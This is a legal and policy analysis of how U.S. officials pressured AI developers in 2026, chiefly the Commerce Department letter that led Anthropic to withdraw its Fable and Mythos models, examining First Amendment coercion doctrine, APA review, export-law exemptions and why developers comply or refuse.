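Senator Blackburn had no power to make Google take Gemma off AI Studio, and the White House cited no legal authority when it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. Officials may make such requests, even bluntly, but the First Amendment bars them from using threats to make a company suppress speech that they could not ban themselves. The Supreme Court developed this rule in cases about books, insurance and social media. The rule is harder to apply to AI because it is unsettled whether withdrawing a model suppresses speech.

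### Persuasion and coercion

In the 1950s, Rhode Island created a commission to protect young people from indecent books. Its duties included educating the public about these books, according to Middle Tennessee State University's online guide to First Amendment law. The commission also sent a distributor lists of titles it found objectionable, reminded him that it could recommend prosecutions, and told him that the police had the lists. A police officer later visited to check what he had done about them. The distributor stopped circulating the titles, and their publishers sued.

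In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled for the publishers and rejected the commission's argument that it had only given advice. The commission could not prosecute anyone itself, but the distributor had reasonably understood its notices as threats, so his compliance was not voluntary.

The modern version of the test comes from the Supreme Court's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, was investigating insurance that the NRA, a gun-rights group, offered its members, some of which illegally covered intentional crimes. After a school shooting in February 2018, she met executives of the insurer Lloyd's. According to the NRA, she told them she would be less interested in unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups, and Lloyd's agreed. In April she sent letters encouraging insurers and banks to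 review their ties with the NRA.

A lower court had found the letters even-handed and unthreatening. The justices unanimously disagreed with its approach, because it had read the letters without considering the meeting. They did not find that Vullo had coerced anyone, since at that early stage they had to assume that the NRA's allegations were true. The test they applied is whether an official's conduct, in context, "could be reasonably understood to convey a threat of adverse government action" in order to punish or suppress speech. Courts look at four things in particular:

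- the official's choice of words and tone
- the official's power over the recipient
- whether the recipient took the message as a threat
- whether the official mentioned bad consequences.

None of these is decisive. An offer of leniency can be as coercive as a threat, so it did not help Vullo's case that she offered to overlook violations rather than threatening to punish them. But the NRA's victory had limited practical value. In 2025 the lower court held that Vullo was immune from damages, because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

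The Supreme Court's decision in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) shows how hard it can be to prove that pressure worked. Two states and five social media users accused dozens of federal officials of pressing platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Court held 6–3 that none of them had standing (the right to bring the case), so it did not decide whether the officials had coerced anyone.

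Causation was hard to show because the platforms had removed similar posts before the officials contacted them, had their own reasons for doing so, and sometimes told officials that a post broke no rule. A plaintiff therefore had to show that a particular official pressed a particular platform about a topic before that platform suppressed the plaintiff's posts on that topic.

Of the plaintiffs in Murthy v. Missouri, the health activist Jill Hines came closest to showing that government pressure had led a platform to restrict her. A White House official had suggested that Facebook stop recommending groups with a history of vaccine misinformation, and about three months later Facebook deleted one of her groups. But Facebook had told the official that it had already stopped recommending health groups, and it had begun limiting the reach of her pages in October 2020, before its talks with the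 White House. Even with a record of more than 26,000 pages, the majority could not confidently trace most of what happened to her to the government. She also wanted an order against future pressure, so she had to show that the pressure was likely to continue, but it had largely subsided by the time she sued in 2022.

Alito (2024), joined by Justices Thomas and Gorsuch, dissented in *Murthy v. Missouri*. He thought that Hines had shown enough, and that officials could now get away with coercion if they were sophisticated about it. He has a point. Vullo allegedly made her offer in one meeting with one company, which makes it easy to trace. An official who calls several companies over many months and never explicitly states a consequence leaves much weaker evidence.

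A developer would have an easier time than Hines because it can testify about why it withdrew its own model, but a customer of the developer would not have that advantage. If a user had sued over Gemma's removal, Google's explanation that people were misusing a tool meant for developers might have been enough to defeat the case.

### Two letters from the same official

Suppose the Commerce Secretary writes to a developer about a jailbreak and asks it to withdraw a model while government testers study the problem. He does not say what will happen if the developer refuses.

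This is probably persuasion. The secretary's power weighs toward coercion, since, as the Supreme Court observed, people react differently to a strongly worded letter from a federal prosecutor than to one from an out-of-state school board. But if power alone made a request coercive, a cabinet member could never lawfully ask a company for anything. A court might well see a threat in even the politest letter, though, if the secretary had restricted a competitor's model two weeks earlier, after the competitor turned down the same request.

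Now suppose he adds one sentence: "I note that your application to export chips to your data center in Malaysia is still pending with this department." He has not said that the two matters are connected, but the company will understand that its application may fail if it refuses, or go through quickly if it agrees. Either message can be coercive. The government's best defense would be that the matters are related, because a developer that can't secure a model may not be trustworthy with more chips. That might work if the department regularly considered model security in chip applications. If it had never done so, the sentence would be hard to explain except as pressure.

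Even the second letter would violate the First Amendment only if the official was also trying to punish or suppress speech. The developer would have a strong case if the secretary wanted the model withdrawn because it criticized the president's trade policy. But if his reason was that the model wrote working exploits, the developer would first have to convince a court that offering the model is a form of speech.

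### Is withdrawing a model a restriction on speech?

A free-speech challenge to an order withdrawing a model needs three premises:

1. The model, its code or its output is protected speech.
2. The order restricts it as speech, and not just as a tool or a product.
3. The government's security interest does not justify the restriction.

The oldest support for the first premise comes from export controls on encryption in the 1990s, when posting a program's source code online could require a license. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, and Peter Junger, a law professor, each sued because they wanted to publish encryption programs. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel in California ruled that source code is expressive because cryptographers use it to explain ideas to each other. It also held that the license requirement was a prior restraint, a ban on speech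 before anyone has spoken, and that officials had too much discretion and no firm deadline. The full court then agreed to rehear the case, which set the ruling aside. The government relaxed the rules before any rehearing took place, so *Bernstein* is influential but not binding.

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court based in Ohio, held that the First Amendment protects source code. It also held that the government may regulate code for what it does if the regulation passes a less demanding test than strict scrutiny. The decision still binds federal courts in that circuit.

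Model weights are a harder case than source code. Nobody can read them to learn an idea, and the *Bernstein* panel expressly left open whether even object code is speech. The government could argue that weights are a machine part, even though they consist of numbers. A developer could cite *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), in which the federal appeals court in New York treated object code as speech. But that court still upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the ban was aimed at what the program did.

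Fable's customers received neither source code nor weights, so a challenge to the June letter would have depended mainly on the model's output. Anthropic could have argued that it shapes Fable's answers through training, much as an editor shapes a newspaper. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated social media companies' selection of posts as expression. But Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked in a separate opinion whether that would still be true if a company left the choices to an AI tool.

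The best-known ruling on chatbot output is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the case about the 14-year-old Florida boy. Judge Anne Conway was not prepared to hold "at this stage" that the output was speech, because the company had not explained why words generated by a language model should count as speech. But she allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive speech. The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed her decision.

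The developer's best argument may be its users' free speech rights. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a federal judge in California blocked most of a state law against election deepfakes, which implies that what a person makes with AI can be that person's own speech. A lawyer who drafts an essay with Fable is also speaking, and she is reading what Fable wrote. The government would reply that she can write with another model or by hand. Her right to receive Fable's answers is also uncertain. In *Murthy*, the Supreme Court recognized such a right only for listeners with a "concrete, specific connection to the speaker". A customer who works with one model every day has a closer connection than someone scrolling through social media, but it isn't clear that a model is a speaker.

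The second premise is the weakest. Lutnick restricted two models regardless of what they were asked or how they answered, apparently because of concern about hacking rather than the opinions they expressed. The government could rely on *Junger*, *Corley* and especially *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld a law that would shut down an app with 170 million American users unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Court assumed that the First Amendment applied, but used a moderate standard of review because Congress's main concern, keeping Americans' data from China, was unrelated to what users said.

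A developer could respond that the danger from a language model lies in its words. An exploit is text, and officials feared what readers would do with it. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court applied a stricter standard of review to a ban on helping terrorist groups when the help consisted of advice. But the June letter cut off answers regardless of their content, including harmless ones about cooking, so it would be odd to treat it as censorship of a particular message.

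This breadth weakens the government's case on the third premise. Even under the moderate standard, a restriction may not burden substantially more speech than necessary. The shutdown cut off Britain's AI Security Institute while it was evaluating the models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), and it is hard to see how that protected anyone from foreign military intelligence. Anthropic's finding that eight other models could reproduce Amazon's demonstration would also help a challenger, as would Lutnick's second letter, in which he relied on a narrower restriction.

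The government would ask for deference. Judges know little about hacking tools, and in *Humanitarian Law Project* the Court did not require proof that the forbidden advice would lead to a particular attack. Officials may also need to act on a credible report before they can test it. This argument is good for a short suspension but much weaker for an open-ended restriction with no published reasons. In the TikTok case, Congress had passed a statute after long study, whereas Lutnick gave no supporting facts.

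Courts' deference to the executive on national security has limits. In her August ruling against the Pentagon's ban on Anthropic, Judge Lin wrote that "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" to retaliate against critics (quoted in Dent, *Judge rules that the Pentagon's Anthropic ban was 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). But she had evidence that officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" (Huamani, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026).

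A retaliation claim of that kind is simpler than the three-premise argument because it doesn't depend on whether a model is speech. The company only has to show that officials restricted its product to punish the company for its own speech. Some critics also suspected retaliation in June, but nobody has produced evidence comparable to what Lin had, and Amazon's report gives the government another explanation.

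### What a court will review

Most lawsuits against federal agencies rely on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets courts set aside agency action that is unlawful or arbitrary. The action usually has to be final, which under *Bennett v. Spear* (1997) means that the agency has finished deciding and that its decision determines rights or duties or has other legal consequences.

An ordinary warning letter fails this test. In *Holistic Candlers v. FDA* (2012), ear candle sellers sued over FDA letters warning them that they were marketing unapproved medical devices. The D.C. Circuit dismissed the case because FDA had not committed itself to enforcement and the letters had not changed the companies' legal duties. A recipient that loses customers because of a warning it believes is wrong may therefore have to wait for an enforcement case to prove it.

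*Sackett v. EPA* (2012) reached the opposite result. The Environmental Protection Agency had ordered an Idaho couple to restore a building lot that it considered a protected wetland. The order imposed duties immediately and exposed the couple to large daily penalties, so the Supreme Court let them sue without waiting for the agency to enforce it. Lutnick's first letter was much more like this order than like FDA's letters, and he could hardly argue that the possibility of changing his decision later kept it from being final.

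A request is hard to challenge under the APA for the same reason a warning is. The request to OpenAI was even harder to challenge because it came from the White House, and the Supreme Court has held that the president is not an "agency" under the Act.

Anthropic could have met the finality test in June and still lost its APA claim. In the 2018 export statute, Congress exempted Commerce's export control functions from most of the APA, including its usual rules on public comment and its chapter on judicial review. A court therefore can't apply the ordinary test of whether the department considered the evidence and explained itself, even to a poorly reasoned letter, if BIS acts within its powers. The exemption is useful because export decisions may depend on intelligence and diplomacy, and a long public process would give buyers time to stock up. But Congress was thinking mainly of goods and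 technology going abroad, and the June letter shut down a service for people in the United States.

Two kinds of claim survive. The first is that officials acted beyond their statutory power. In June, Anthropic could have made this claim by arguing that letting a foreigner use a hosted model is not an export. It might well have won that argument on a fresh reading of the statute and regulations, but a court hearing this kind of claim asks only whether the agency clearly violated a specific limit on its power.

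The closest precedent is *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022). Commerce had put a Chinese textile company on the Entity List over alleged forced labor, and the company argued that the export statute did not allow listing for human rights abuses. The D.C. Circuit noted the exemption from the APA and refused to suspend the listing because the department had not violated any clear and mandatory provision. In a 2025 case, the Supreme Court compared claims of this type to a "Hail Mary pass", a long throw in football that rarely succeeds. BIS's past advice on cloud services would embarrass the government, but it is non-binding and may not be clear enough to count as a limit. The notice process the House members said Commerce had skipped is a more specific requirement, but it applies to only one of Lutnick's two grounds.

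The second kind is a constitutional claim. The Supreme Court has long read statutes as barring such claims only if Congress says so very clearly. Besides a free speech claim, a developer could argue that the government denied it due process. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), a company with Chinese owners challenged a presidential order to sell its wind farms near a Navy site. The D.C. Circuit held that the government should have shown the company the unclassified evidence and let it respond, although the statute barred review of the president's decision itself.

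Anthropic had received only verbal evidence before the letter, so *Ralls* seems to help its case. The government would answer that Ralls already owned the wind farms, whereas courts have long held that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreigners. It would add that Anthropic chose to cut off its American customers, and Anthropic would reply that it had no real choice. Even if Anthropic won on this point, the court might order only a proper explanation and a chance to respond, after which Lutnick could send the same letter again.

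A company can also ignore an order and raise its objections when the government seeks penalties. Its executives would then risk prison if a court rejected the company's untested reading of export law.

### Secrecy and time

Outsiders can't sue over a letter they don't know about. In June, customers knew what to challenge because Anthropic announced the shutdown and Bloomberg published the letter. If a developer quietly dropped a feature after a private call, its customers might never learn that an official was involved.

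Secrecy is also a problem once a case begins. The government can ask a judge to read classified evidence without showing it to the developer. This protects the government's sources, but a developer that hasn't seen a secret report can't explain, for example, that the demonstration in it would work equally well on a competitor's model.

The time a lawsuit takes may matter even more. Lin suspended the Pentagon's measures 17 days after Anthropic sued, which is quick for a case of that size, but the full ruling took until late August. If Anthropic had sued over Lutnick's letter on June 13 and a judge had also taken 17 days, the order would have come on June 30, the day Lutnick lifted the restrictions. A judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours or days, but would have reason to hesitate before restoring foreigners' access to a model that the government had just called a security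 risk.

### The lawsuit over the June letter

Anthropic is not known to have sued over the letter, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, an American company in San Jose, makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, and its development team includes Canadians who work in Canada. It sued the government in federal court in Washington on June 23. The defendants included Lutnick, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026).

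Legion said it had lost its central software development tool overnight and could never catch up in such a fast-moving field. CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access* reports that Legion asked the judge to set the directive aside and planned to seek a preliminary order against its enforcement. Anthropic was not a party to the suit. When asked about it, the company repeated that it was "grateful to the administration" for working to resolve the matter.

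Legion was well placed to avoid the causation problem in *Murthy* because it could point to a written order, a shutdown within hours and a statement from Anthropic that the order was the reason. Its Canadian developers belonged to the group that the letter expressly covered, so it did not need to argue about Anthropic's decision to cut off Americans too.

Legion's legal theories were weaker. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion claimed that the directive went beyond what was allowed by the export statute, the APA and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the law behind most U.S. economic sanctions. The export exemption would have been an obstacle to the APA claim. The IEEPA claim relied on a provision that bars the president from using that law to restrict "informational materials" such as books and films.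 Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds it arguable that Fable and its outputs qualify, and traces the export regulations' exclusion of published software to the same First Amendment values. But Lutnick had cited the export statute, which has no equivalent provision, so the government could have said that IEEPA was irrelevant. Legion's best claim was therefore that he had exceeded his powers under the export statute.

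No judge ruled on any of this. Lutnick lifted the restrictions a week after Legion sued, and Legion had dropped its claims by July 7 (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*).

Legion could have tried to continue in court. Courts normally dismiss a case once the disputed order is gone, but they make exceptions when the government stops voluntarily and might start again, or when an order is too short-lived to review in time and the same plaintiff is likely to face another. Kessler's July remark about restricting other developers' models might have helped Legion show that the government could act again. But Legion had Fable back, so it would have been paying lawyers for a ruling that mainly helped other companies. It was also unlikely to be compensated, because the usual lawsuit against a federal agency can undo an order but can't recover the business lost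 while the order was in force.

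## Why developers comply, bargain or refuse

Between February and June 2026, Anthropic refused one federal demand, obeyed another and then bargained over how to get its models back. OpenAI accepted a limit that no law required. Legal force explains some of these differences, but a developer must also consider what it would lose by complying, how soon it would be penalized for refusing and whether a court could act in time to help.

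### The cases side by side

The best-documented demands compare as follows. The letters to Nvidia and Synopsys concerned chips and design software, not models, but Commerce used the same kind of instrument with Anthropic.

| Case | Instrument | Legal force | Demand | Response | Time to respond | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon and Anthropic, February 2026 | Threat | None | Accept "all lawful uses" of Claude | Refused, later sued | Two days | Government-wide ban and two risk designations; one court struck down the first designation, another upheld the second |
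| Officials' calls to Anthropic, June 12, 2026 | Request with a deadline | None | Take the new models offline | Disputed the danger and kept them online | Deadline passed | Commerce letter the same day |
| Commerce letter to Anthropic, June 12, 2026 | Directive | Binding, if valid | Get a license before giving any foreigner access | Withdrew both models for everyone, then bargained | Under five hours | Lifted after 18 days |
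| White House and OpenAI, June 2026 | Request | None | Limit GPT-5.6 to approved customers | Agreed | Not public | General release on July 9 |
| Commerce and Nvidia, April 2025 | Directive | Binding | Get a license to sell the H20 chip to China | Stopped shipments, then bargained | At once | Promise of licenses, later tied to a share of revenue |
| Commerce and Synopsys, May 2025 | Directive | Binding | Get a license for customers in China | Halted sales there | At once | Withdrawn after five weeks, in a trade truce |
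| FTC and Character Technologies, September 2025 | Order to answer questions | Binding, for information only | Information on children's safety | Ended open-ended chat for minors | Seven weeks | Legal trouble continued |
| Senator Blackburn and Google, October 2025 | Public letter | None | Shut Gemma down | Removed it from one website | Hours | Model still available elsewhere |
| Regulators and xAI, January 2026 | Investigations | Binding laws in some places | Stop sexualized images of real people | Restricted image editing on X | Two days after Britain's inquiry began | Reports of easy workarounds |

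All three companies that received a license requirement obeyed it immediately. When officials could not legally enforce a demand, companies' responses ranged from full agreement to open refusal.

### What each choice costs

A developer that complies loses revenue for as long as the restriction lasts. It also loses some of its customers' trust, because a business whose main tool became unavailable overnight may keep a competitor's model as a backup from then on. In June, Anthropic's customers could switch to OpenAI's leading models. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* notes that the restrictions did not cover those models, which had shown comparable abilities.

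A developer that refuses risks fines, criminal charges against its executives, lost contracts and retaliation in a later dispute. It has to weight each risk by its probability and consider how long the dispute might last, since fines can add up until a court rules and lost revenue keeps growing until officials relent.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an order forces a developer to withdraw a model that earns $10 million a day. The developer expects talks to end the restriction after 20 days, so complying would cost it $200 million in revenue. It expects lost trust to cost another $100 million.

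The developer could instead keep the model online and fight the order in court. It makes these estimates:

- The court will take 60 days to rule, and there is a 50% chance that it upholds the order. The developer would then owe $10 million for each of those days.
- There is a 5% chance of a criminal case against its executives, which the company would pay $2 billion to avoid.
- There is a 50% chance of losing government contracts worth $100 million.
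- There is a 40% chance of later retaliation that costs $500 million.
- If it loses in court, it will have to withdraw the model after all and bear the full cost of complying.

| Expected cost in millions of dollars (invented) | Restriction lasts 20 days | Restriction lasts 180 days |
|---|---|---|
| Lost revenue | 200 | 1,800 |
| Lost trust | 100 | 100 |
| **Total if it complies** | **300** | **1,900** |
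| Fines | 300 | 300 |
| Criminal case | 100 | 100 |
| Lost contracts | 50 | 50 |
| Retaliation | 200 | 200 |
| Withdrawal after losing in court | 150 | 950 |
| **Total if it refuses** | **800** | **1,600** |

A developer does better to comply with a 20-day restriction but to fight a 180-day one, if nothing else differs. At 120 days, the two choices leave it equally well off.

The developer could also withdraw the model and sue, which avoids the fines and the criminal risk. If the restriction would otherwise last 180 days and the chances of lost contracts and retaliation stay the same, this would cost $1.55 billion, slightly less than defying the order. With a 20-day restriction, the talks would end before the court ruled, so the lawsuit would only antagonize the government.

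Executives can't know these probabilities. The model also treats the company as a single person, but the executives who decide would face prison themselves, while the shareholders would bear most of the lost revenue. Executives may therefore comply even when fighting would cost the company less.

Even so, the example helps explain why Anthropic did not sue over the June letter. It had a reasonable case, because hosted access may not count as an export. But it also had reason to expect a short restriction, since a U.S. official told the Financial Times, in a story carried by The Irish Times, that patching the jailbreak could end the standoff. That was uncertain, because security experts said such a fix would take weeks and might not prevent new jailbreaks. The AI blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, thought that Anthropic could not challenge the order but would plausibly win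 if it did. These claims are compatible, because a good legal case is of little use if the dispute is likely to end before a judge decides it.

### Anthropic's two answers

The most useful comparison is between Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon in February and its compliance with Commerce in June. The company had the same chief executive both times, less than four months apart, so the different responses must be due to something else that had changed.

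Anthropic could lawfully refuse to sign a contract, so it risked neither fines nor prison in February. In the June letter, according to Freifeld, Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". Anthropic also had less time to respond in June, because every hour the models stayed online could have added violations. In the contract dispute, the Pentagon had given its staff 180 days to remove Claude, and Anthropic got a court to suspend several of the measures within weeks.

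The demands also differed in whether they conflicted with Anthropic's principles. Accepting all lawful uses would have meant giving up two limits that Amodei defended on principle. Taking Fable offline was expensive but did not require the company to do anything it considered wrong, and in April it had already chosen to hold back the first Mythos model from the public. That step was also easier to reverse. Anthropic restored Fable the day after Commerce lifted the controls, but it would have had trouble regaining a contract term it had given up to the military.

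Principle is a more convincing explanation for Anthropic's February refusal than its low dependence on federal business. Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*, a Reuters story, reports that contracts with government agencies bring in less than 1% of the company's annual revenue. But Hegseth had also threatened Anthropic's business with the department's partners, so the company was risking far more than its federal sales, though Amodei may not have expected Hegseth to go so far.

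Because these differences all point in the same direction, the comparison can't show whether legal force or principle explains the developers' choices. The events of June 12 are better evidence. According to an Anthropic source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), officials made their 90-minute demand at 1 p.m.

The models were still online when Lutnick's letter arrived, almost three hours after that deadline, and Anthropic withdrew them that evening. The company, the models and the government's concern were the same all day. The main change was that Anthropic now had an apparent legal duty, which makes this the strongest evidence in any of the cases that legal force matters.

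The letter also showed that officials were serious, which Anthropic may have doubted during the calls. But the company does not seem to have simply come to agree with them. In its statement that evening, Anthropic said it was disabling the models "to ensure compliance" and still described the jailbreak as narrow.

A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order "would have never happened" if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. If so, Anthropic might have lost less by granting the request than by refusing it. But Anthropic could not have been sure of that at 1 p.m., and a developer that withdraws a model whenever an official asks will probably get more such requests.

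### Agreement without an order

OpenAI had little to lose by accepting the demand to limit GPT-5.6, and it had reason to expect something worse if it refused. Legal force can't explain why it agreed. The day after the Anthropic letter, an administration official told Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would need to go through the administration, and OpenAI considered GPT-5.6 at that level. Another person, whom Axios described only as familiar with the matter, predicted that companies "will not screw with the White House".

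Research on other industries partly supports the idea that companies learn from penalties on their competitors. Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan surveyed 233 U.S. firms for *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior* (2005), and 63% said they had taken some step to improve compliance after hearing about environmental enforcement against other firms. But the researchers concluded that such news usually served as a reminder to check existing routines, not as a new threat, because most firms were already complying. OpenAI had no published rule to comply with, so the threat may have mattered more in its case.

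How much of a demand a company grants also depends on the burden of complying. Google, with Gemma, and X, with Grok, each chose an easy, partial step that might satisfy their critics. Anthropic had no such option on the first day in June because it couldn't tell which users the order covered.

Anthropic may also have been cautious in June because of its pending stock offering. On June 1, eleven days before the letter, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Investors dislike open-ended legal fights. According to Mint, the offering could value the company at $2 trillion. One percent of that is $20 billion, a hundred times the maximum value of its Pentagon contract.

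But Anthropic kept fighting the Pentagon in court while it prepared the offering. On October 13, less than two weeks before the prospectus became public, it asked the D.C. Circuit for a rehearing. The offering therefore did not make it avoid all litigation against the government. An offering can also make complying less attractive, since investors may worry about a company that officials can shut down with a letter.

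The prospectus contains little about why Anthropic chose as it did. About 94 of its roughly 300 pages describe risks, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). One is that the Pentagon dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and make customers delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes another, "disproportionate regulatory action" over the company's views on safety. Companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so the list is better evidence of what Anthropic's lawyers consider possible than of what motivated Amodei in June.

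Anthropic's fear of retaliation has some basis. After the June order, Hegseth wrote on X that "every passing day" proved him right to have thrown the company out of his department, although the administration denied any link between the two disputes. Yet The Irish Times reported that the Pentagon and other agencies were still using Anthropic's most advanced models at the time. Anthropic had so far lost less federal business by refusing than Hegseth's post suggested.

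Some developers may also comply because they share the official's concern. Anthropic warns investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", yet it disagreed with the government that Fable's jailbreak was serious. Its reputation for such warnings may still have made a lawsuit unattractive, because it would have had to ask a judge to put back online a model that the government called a security risk. No one at Anthropic is known to have given this as a reason.

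### When the letter came first but may not have been the cause

After an official writes to a developer, the developer sometimes changes its product for reasons that have little to do with the letter. The clearest way to tell whether the letter caused the change is to ask what the developer would have done without it. Nobody can observe that, but some facts make it easier to guess.

The evidence that the letter caused Fable's withdrawal is unusually strong. Anthropic had declined to withdraw the model a few hours before it did, named the letter as its reason, and restored access when the Commerce Department lifted the controls. For Gemma, the only evidence is the timing. The evidence is weaker still for Character.AI, which faced several other pressures at once.

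The same findings that prompt an official's letter can also prompt the developer to act. According to The Irish Times, Amazon shared its findings on Fable with Anthropic before raising them with the government, so Anthropic might have trained a stricter classifier even without the letter, perhaps later and with fewer false alarms. The letter caused the shutdown, but it is less certain that it caused the lasting change to the product.

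The same doubt applies to OpenAI. It already had its own program for giving selected partners early access, so it might have released GPT-5.6 in stages even if the White House had not asked. In that case, the White House mainly influenced who the first customers were and how long everyone else waited.

There are also very few cases. Three of the nine in the table involve Anthropic, and those three are not independent of one another, because the company's experience with the Pentagon probably affected how both sides behaved in June. Most of what the public knows about those calls comes from unnamed people with an interest in how the events are portrayed.

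The cases that never became public may differ from those that did. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders don't know which models the administration's unpublished framework covers or whether it restricts sharing them with foreign governments. A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Yet officials had been clearing developers' early customers by email, and few people would know about those messages without Protect Democracy's lawsuit.

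If developers quietly grant most private requests, the public cases understate how often they comply. But some developers may have refused a request and suffered no consequences. Neither side has much reason to publicize such a refusal, since publicity would make the official look weak and the developer would risk provoking him. The known cases may therefore make refusal look more dangerous than it usually is.

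## The case for and against governing by individual letter

Lutnick's letter of June 12 worked as an emergency measure, taking two models off the market the same evening. Some of its critics accept that the government should have such a power. Brad Carson, who heads Public First, a political group that campaigns for AI safety, called it "certainly appropriate" for the government to recall dangerous products, including AI models. But according to Gold, he described the approach in June as "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless". He wants officials to use the power openly and fairly, but nothing obliges them to do so when they write to a single company.

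### What officials gain from a letter

The main advantage of a letter is speed. Fable was already publicly available when Amazon's researchers found a way past its safeguards, so an attacker who found the same method could have used it at once. Officials need time to draft even a rule that takes effect immediately, and a new statute takes far longer. Emil Michael of the Defense Department cited the two hours it took to place Anthropic under export controls as proof that the government would act. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) reports that the same speed caused widespread concern in the industry.

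Acting quickly helps only if the danger is urgent. If Anthropic was right that eight other models could produce the same demonstration, the government gained little by closing Fable on Friday night instead of the following week. Urgency also can't account for the lack of a public explanation from Lutnick a week later, because an official who has to act immediately can still publish his reasons a few days afterward.

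A letter also lets officials act on evidence they can't publish. Semafor's source claimed that the White House suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. If it did, publishing the evidence might have shown the group how American agencies had detected the access. This is a good reason to keep the evidence from the public, but a weaker reason to keep it from Anthropic, which held a Top Secret facility clearance.

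Officials can also send a letter without waiting for Congress. In September, Trump said that existing authorities give the government adequate tools, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). The sponsors of a replacement law partly concede this point in Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), which says that the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" to shut the models down. In June, officials could reasonably say that their only alternative to an ill-fitting law was to do nothing. That will be harder to say in later emergencies if the president discourages Congress from passing a better law.

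Finally, a letter is easy to withdraw. Lutnick narrowed the restriction after two weeks and lifted it after 18 days, whereas the AI Diffusion Rule remained in the regulations for a year and a half after officials decided not to enforce it. But his letter had no end date, so he could just as easily have left the restriction in place, and lifting it did not restore the working time customers had lost.

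### The objections and how well they hold up

Kevin Frazier, a research fellow at the libertarian Cato Institute, objected that a few people were making AI policy "behind closed doors in response to non-public reports", according to The National. Other developers could not tell from Lutnick's letter what would lead the government to send another. The government can reply that the regulation contains a standard, an unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use, and that a precise technical threshold would soon be out of date.

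That reply is only partly convincing, because nobody outside the government knows how large a risk is unacceptable. This objection is the best supported, since reporters have seen the letter and officials publicly disagreed about what would end the restriction. The White House's voluntary framework did not help outsiders learn the threshold. It remained secret even after more than two dozen AI safety advocates from the left and the right asked for its release, IAPP reports.

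The complaint about unequal treatment is also well documented, though the reasons for the difference are disputed. The administration reportedly considered GPT-5.6 as capable as Mythos, yet it gave OpenAI a request and Anthropic a directive. Officials could answer that GPT-5.6 had not been launched, so there was nothing to recall, and that OpenAI agreed to what they asked. GPT-5.5 is harder for them to explain, because it was already public and, in Anthropic's tests, could produce the same demonstration as Fable. They would have to say that they feared what else Fable could do, which may be true, but they have published nothing to support it.

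Dean Ball, who helped write Trump's AI Action Plan, warned on X that officials' treatment of Anthropic would one day "be used against you", whichever party his readers supported. Sacks denied any link to the Pentagon dispute, but a few hours earlier he had accused the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy", meaning stoking fears to get rules that suit it. His accusation shows hostility, but not that hostility was the reason for the letter.

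The evidence of punishment in June is therefore weak, but there is stronger evidence that letters leave room for it. Judge Lin was able to find that officials had retaliated against Anthropic in February, using a different instrument, because she had records of what they had said and done. An official who writes privately and gives no reasons leaves less for a judge to examine, and the law already limits what courts can review in export cases. Neil Chilson, a former acting chief technologist at the FTC, predicted that companies would "have to perform for decision makers and hope they make the cut".

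Mark MacCarthy, a senior fellow at Georgetown University's Institute for Technology Law and Policy, worried most about customers abroad. He asked why any company would rely on American models for an important task if the government could have them withdrawn at any moment. A supporter of the letter might answer that foreign customers would trust American models even less after one had helped a hostile army, and that Fable came back worldwide within three weeks.

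Foreign users lost access, including the Canadian developers at Legion LegalTech. But MacCarthy was making a prediction, and there are no public figures on how many foreign customers left Anthropic or chose another country's models because of the letter. His prediction is plausible mainly because switching is easy. A business can keep a Chinese model such as Kimi in reserve while still using Claude. It can also download the weights of many Chinese models, and no government could then switch them off.

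### The experts' open letter

People who defend computer networks objected that the order hurt them. On June 14, a group led by Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, published an open letter titled "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections" to Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. It soon had more than 100 signatories. The signatories asked the government to lift the directive, saying it could help America's adversaries more than it hurt them, according to AP's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions* (2026).

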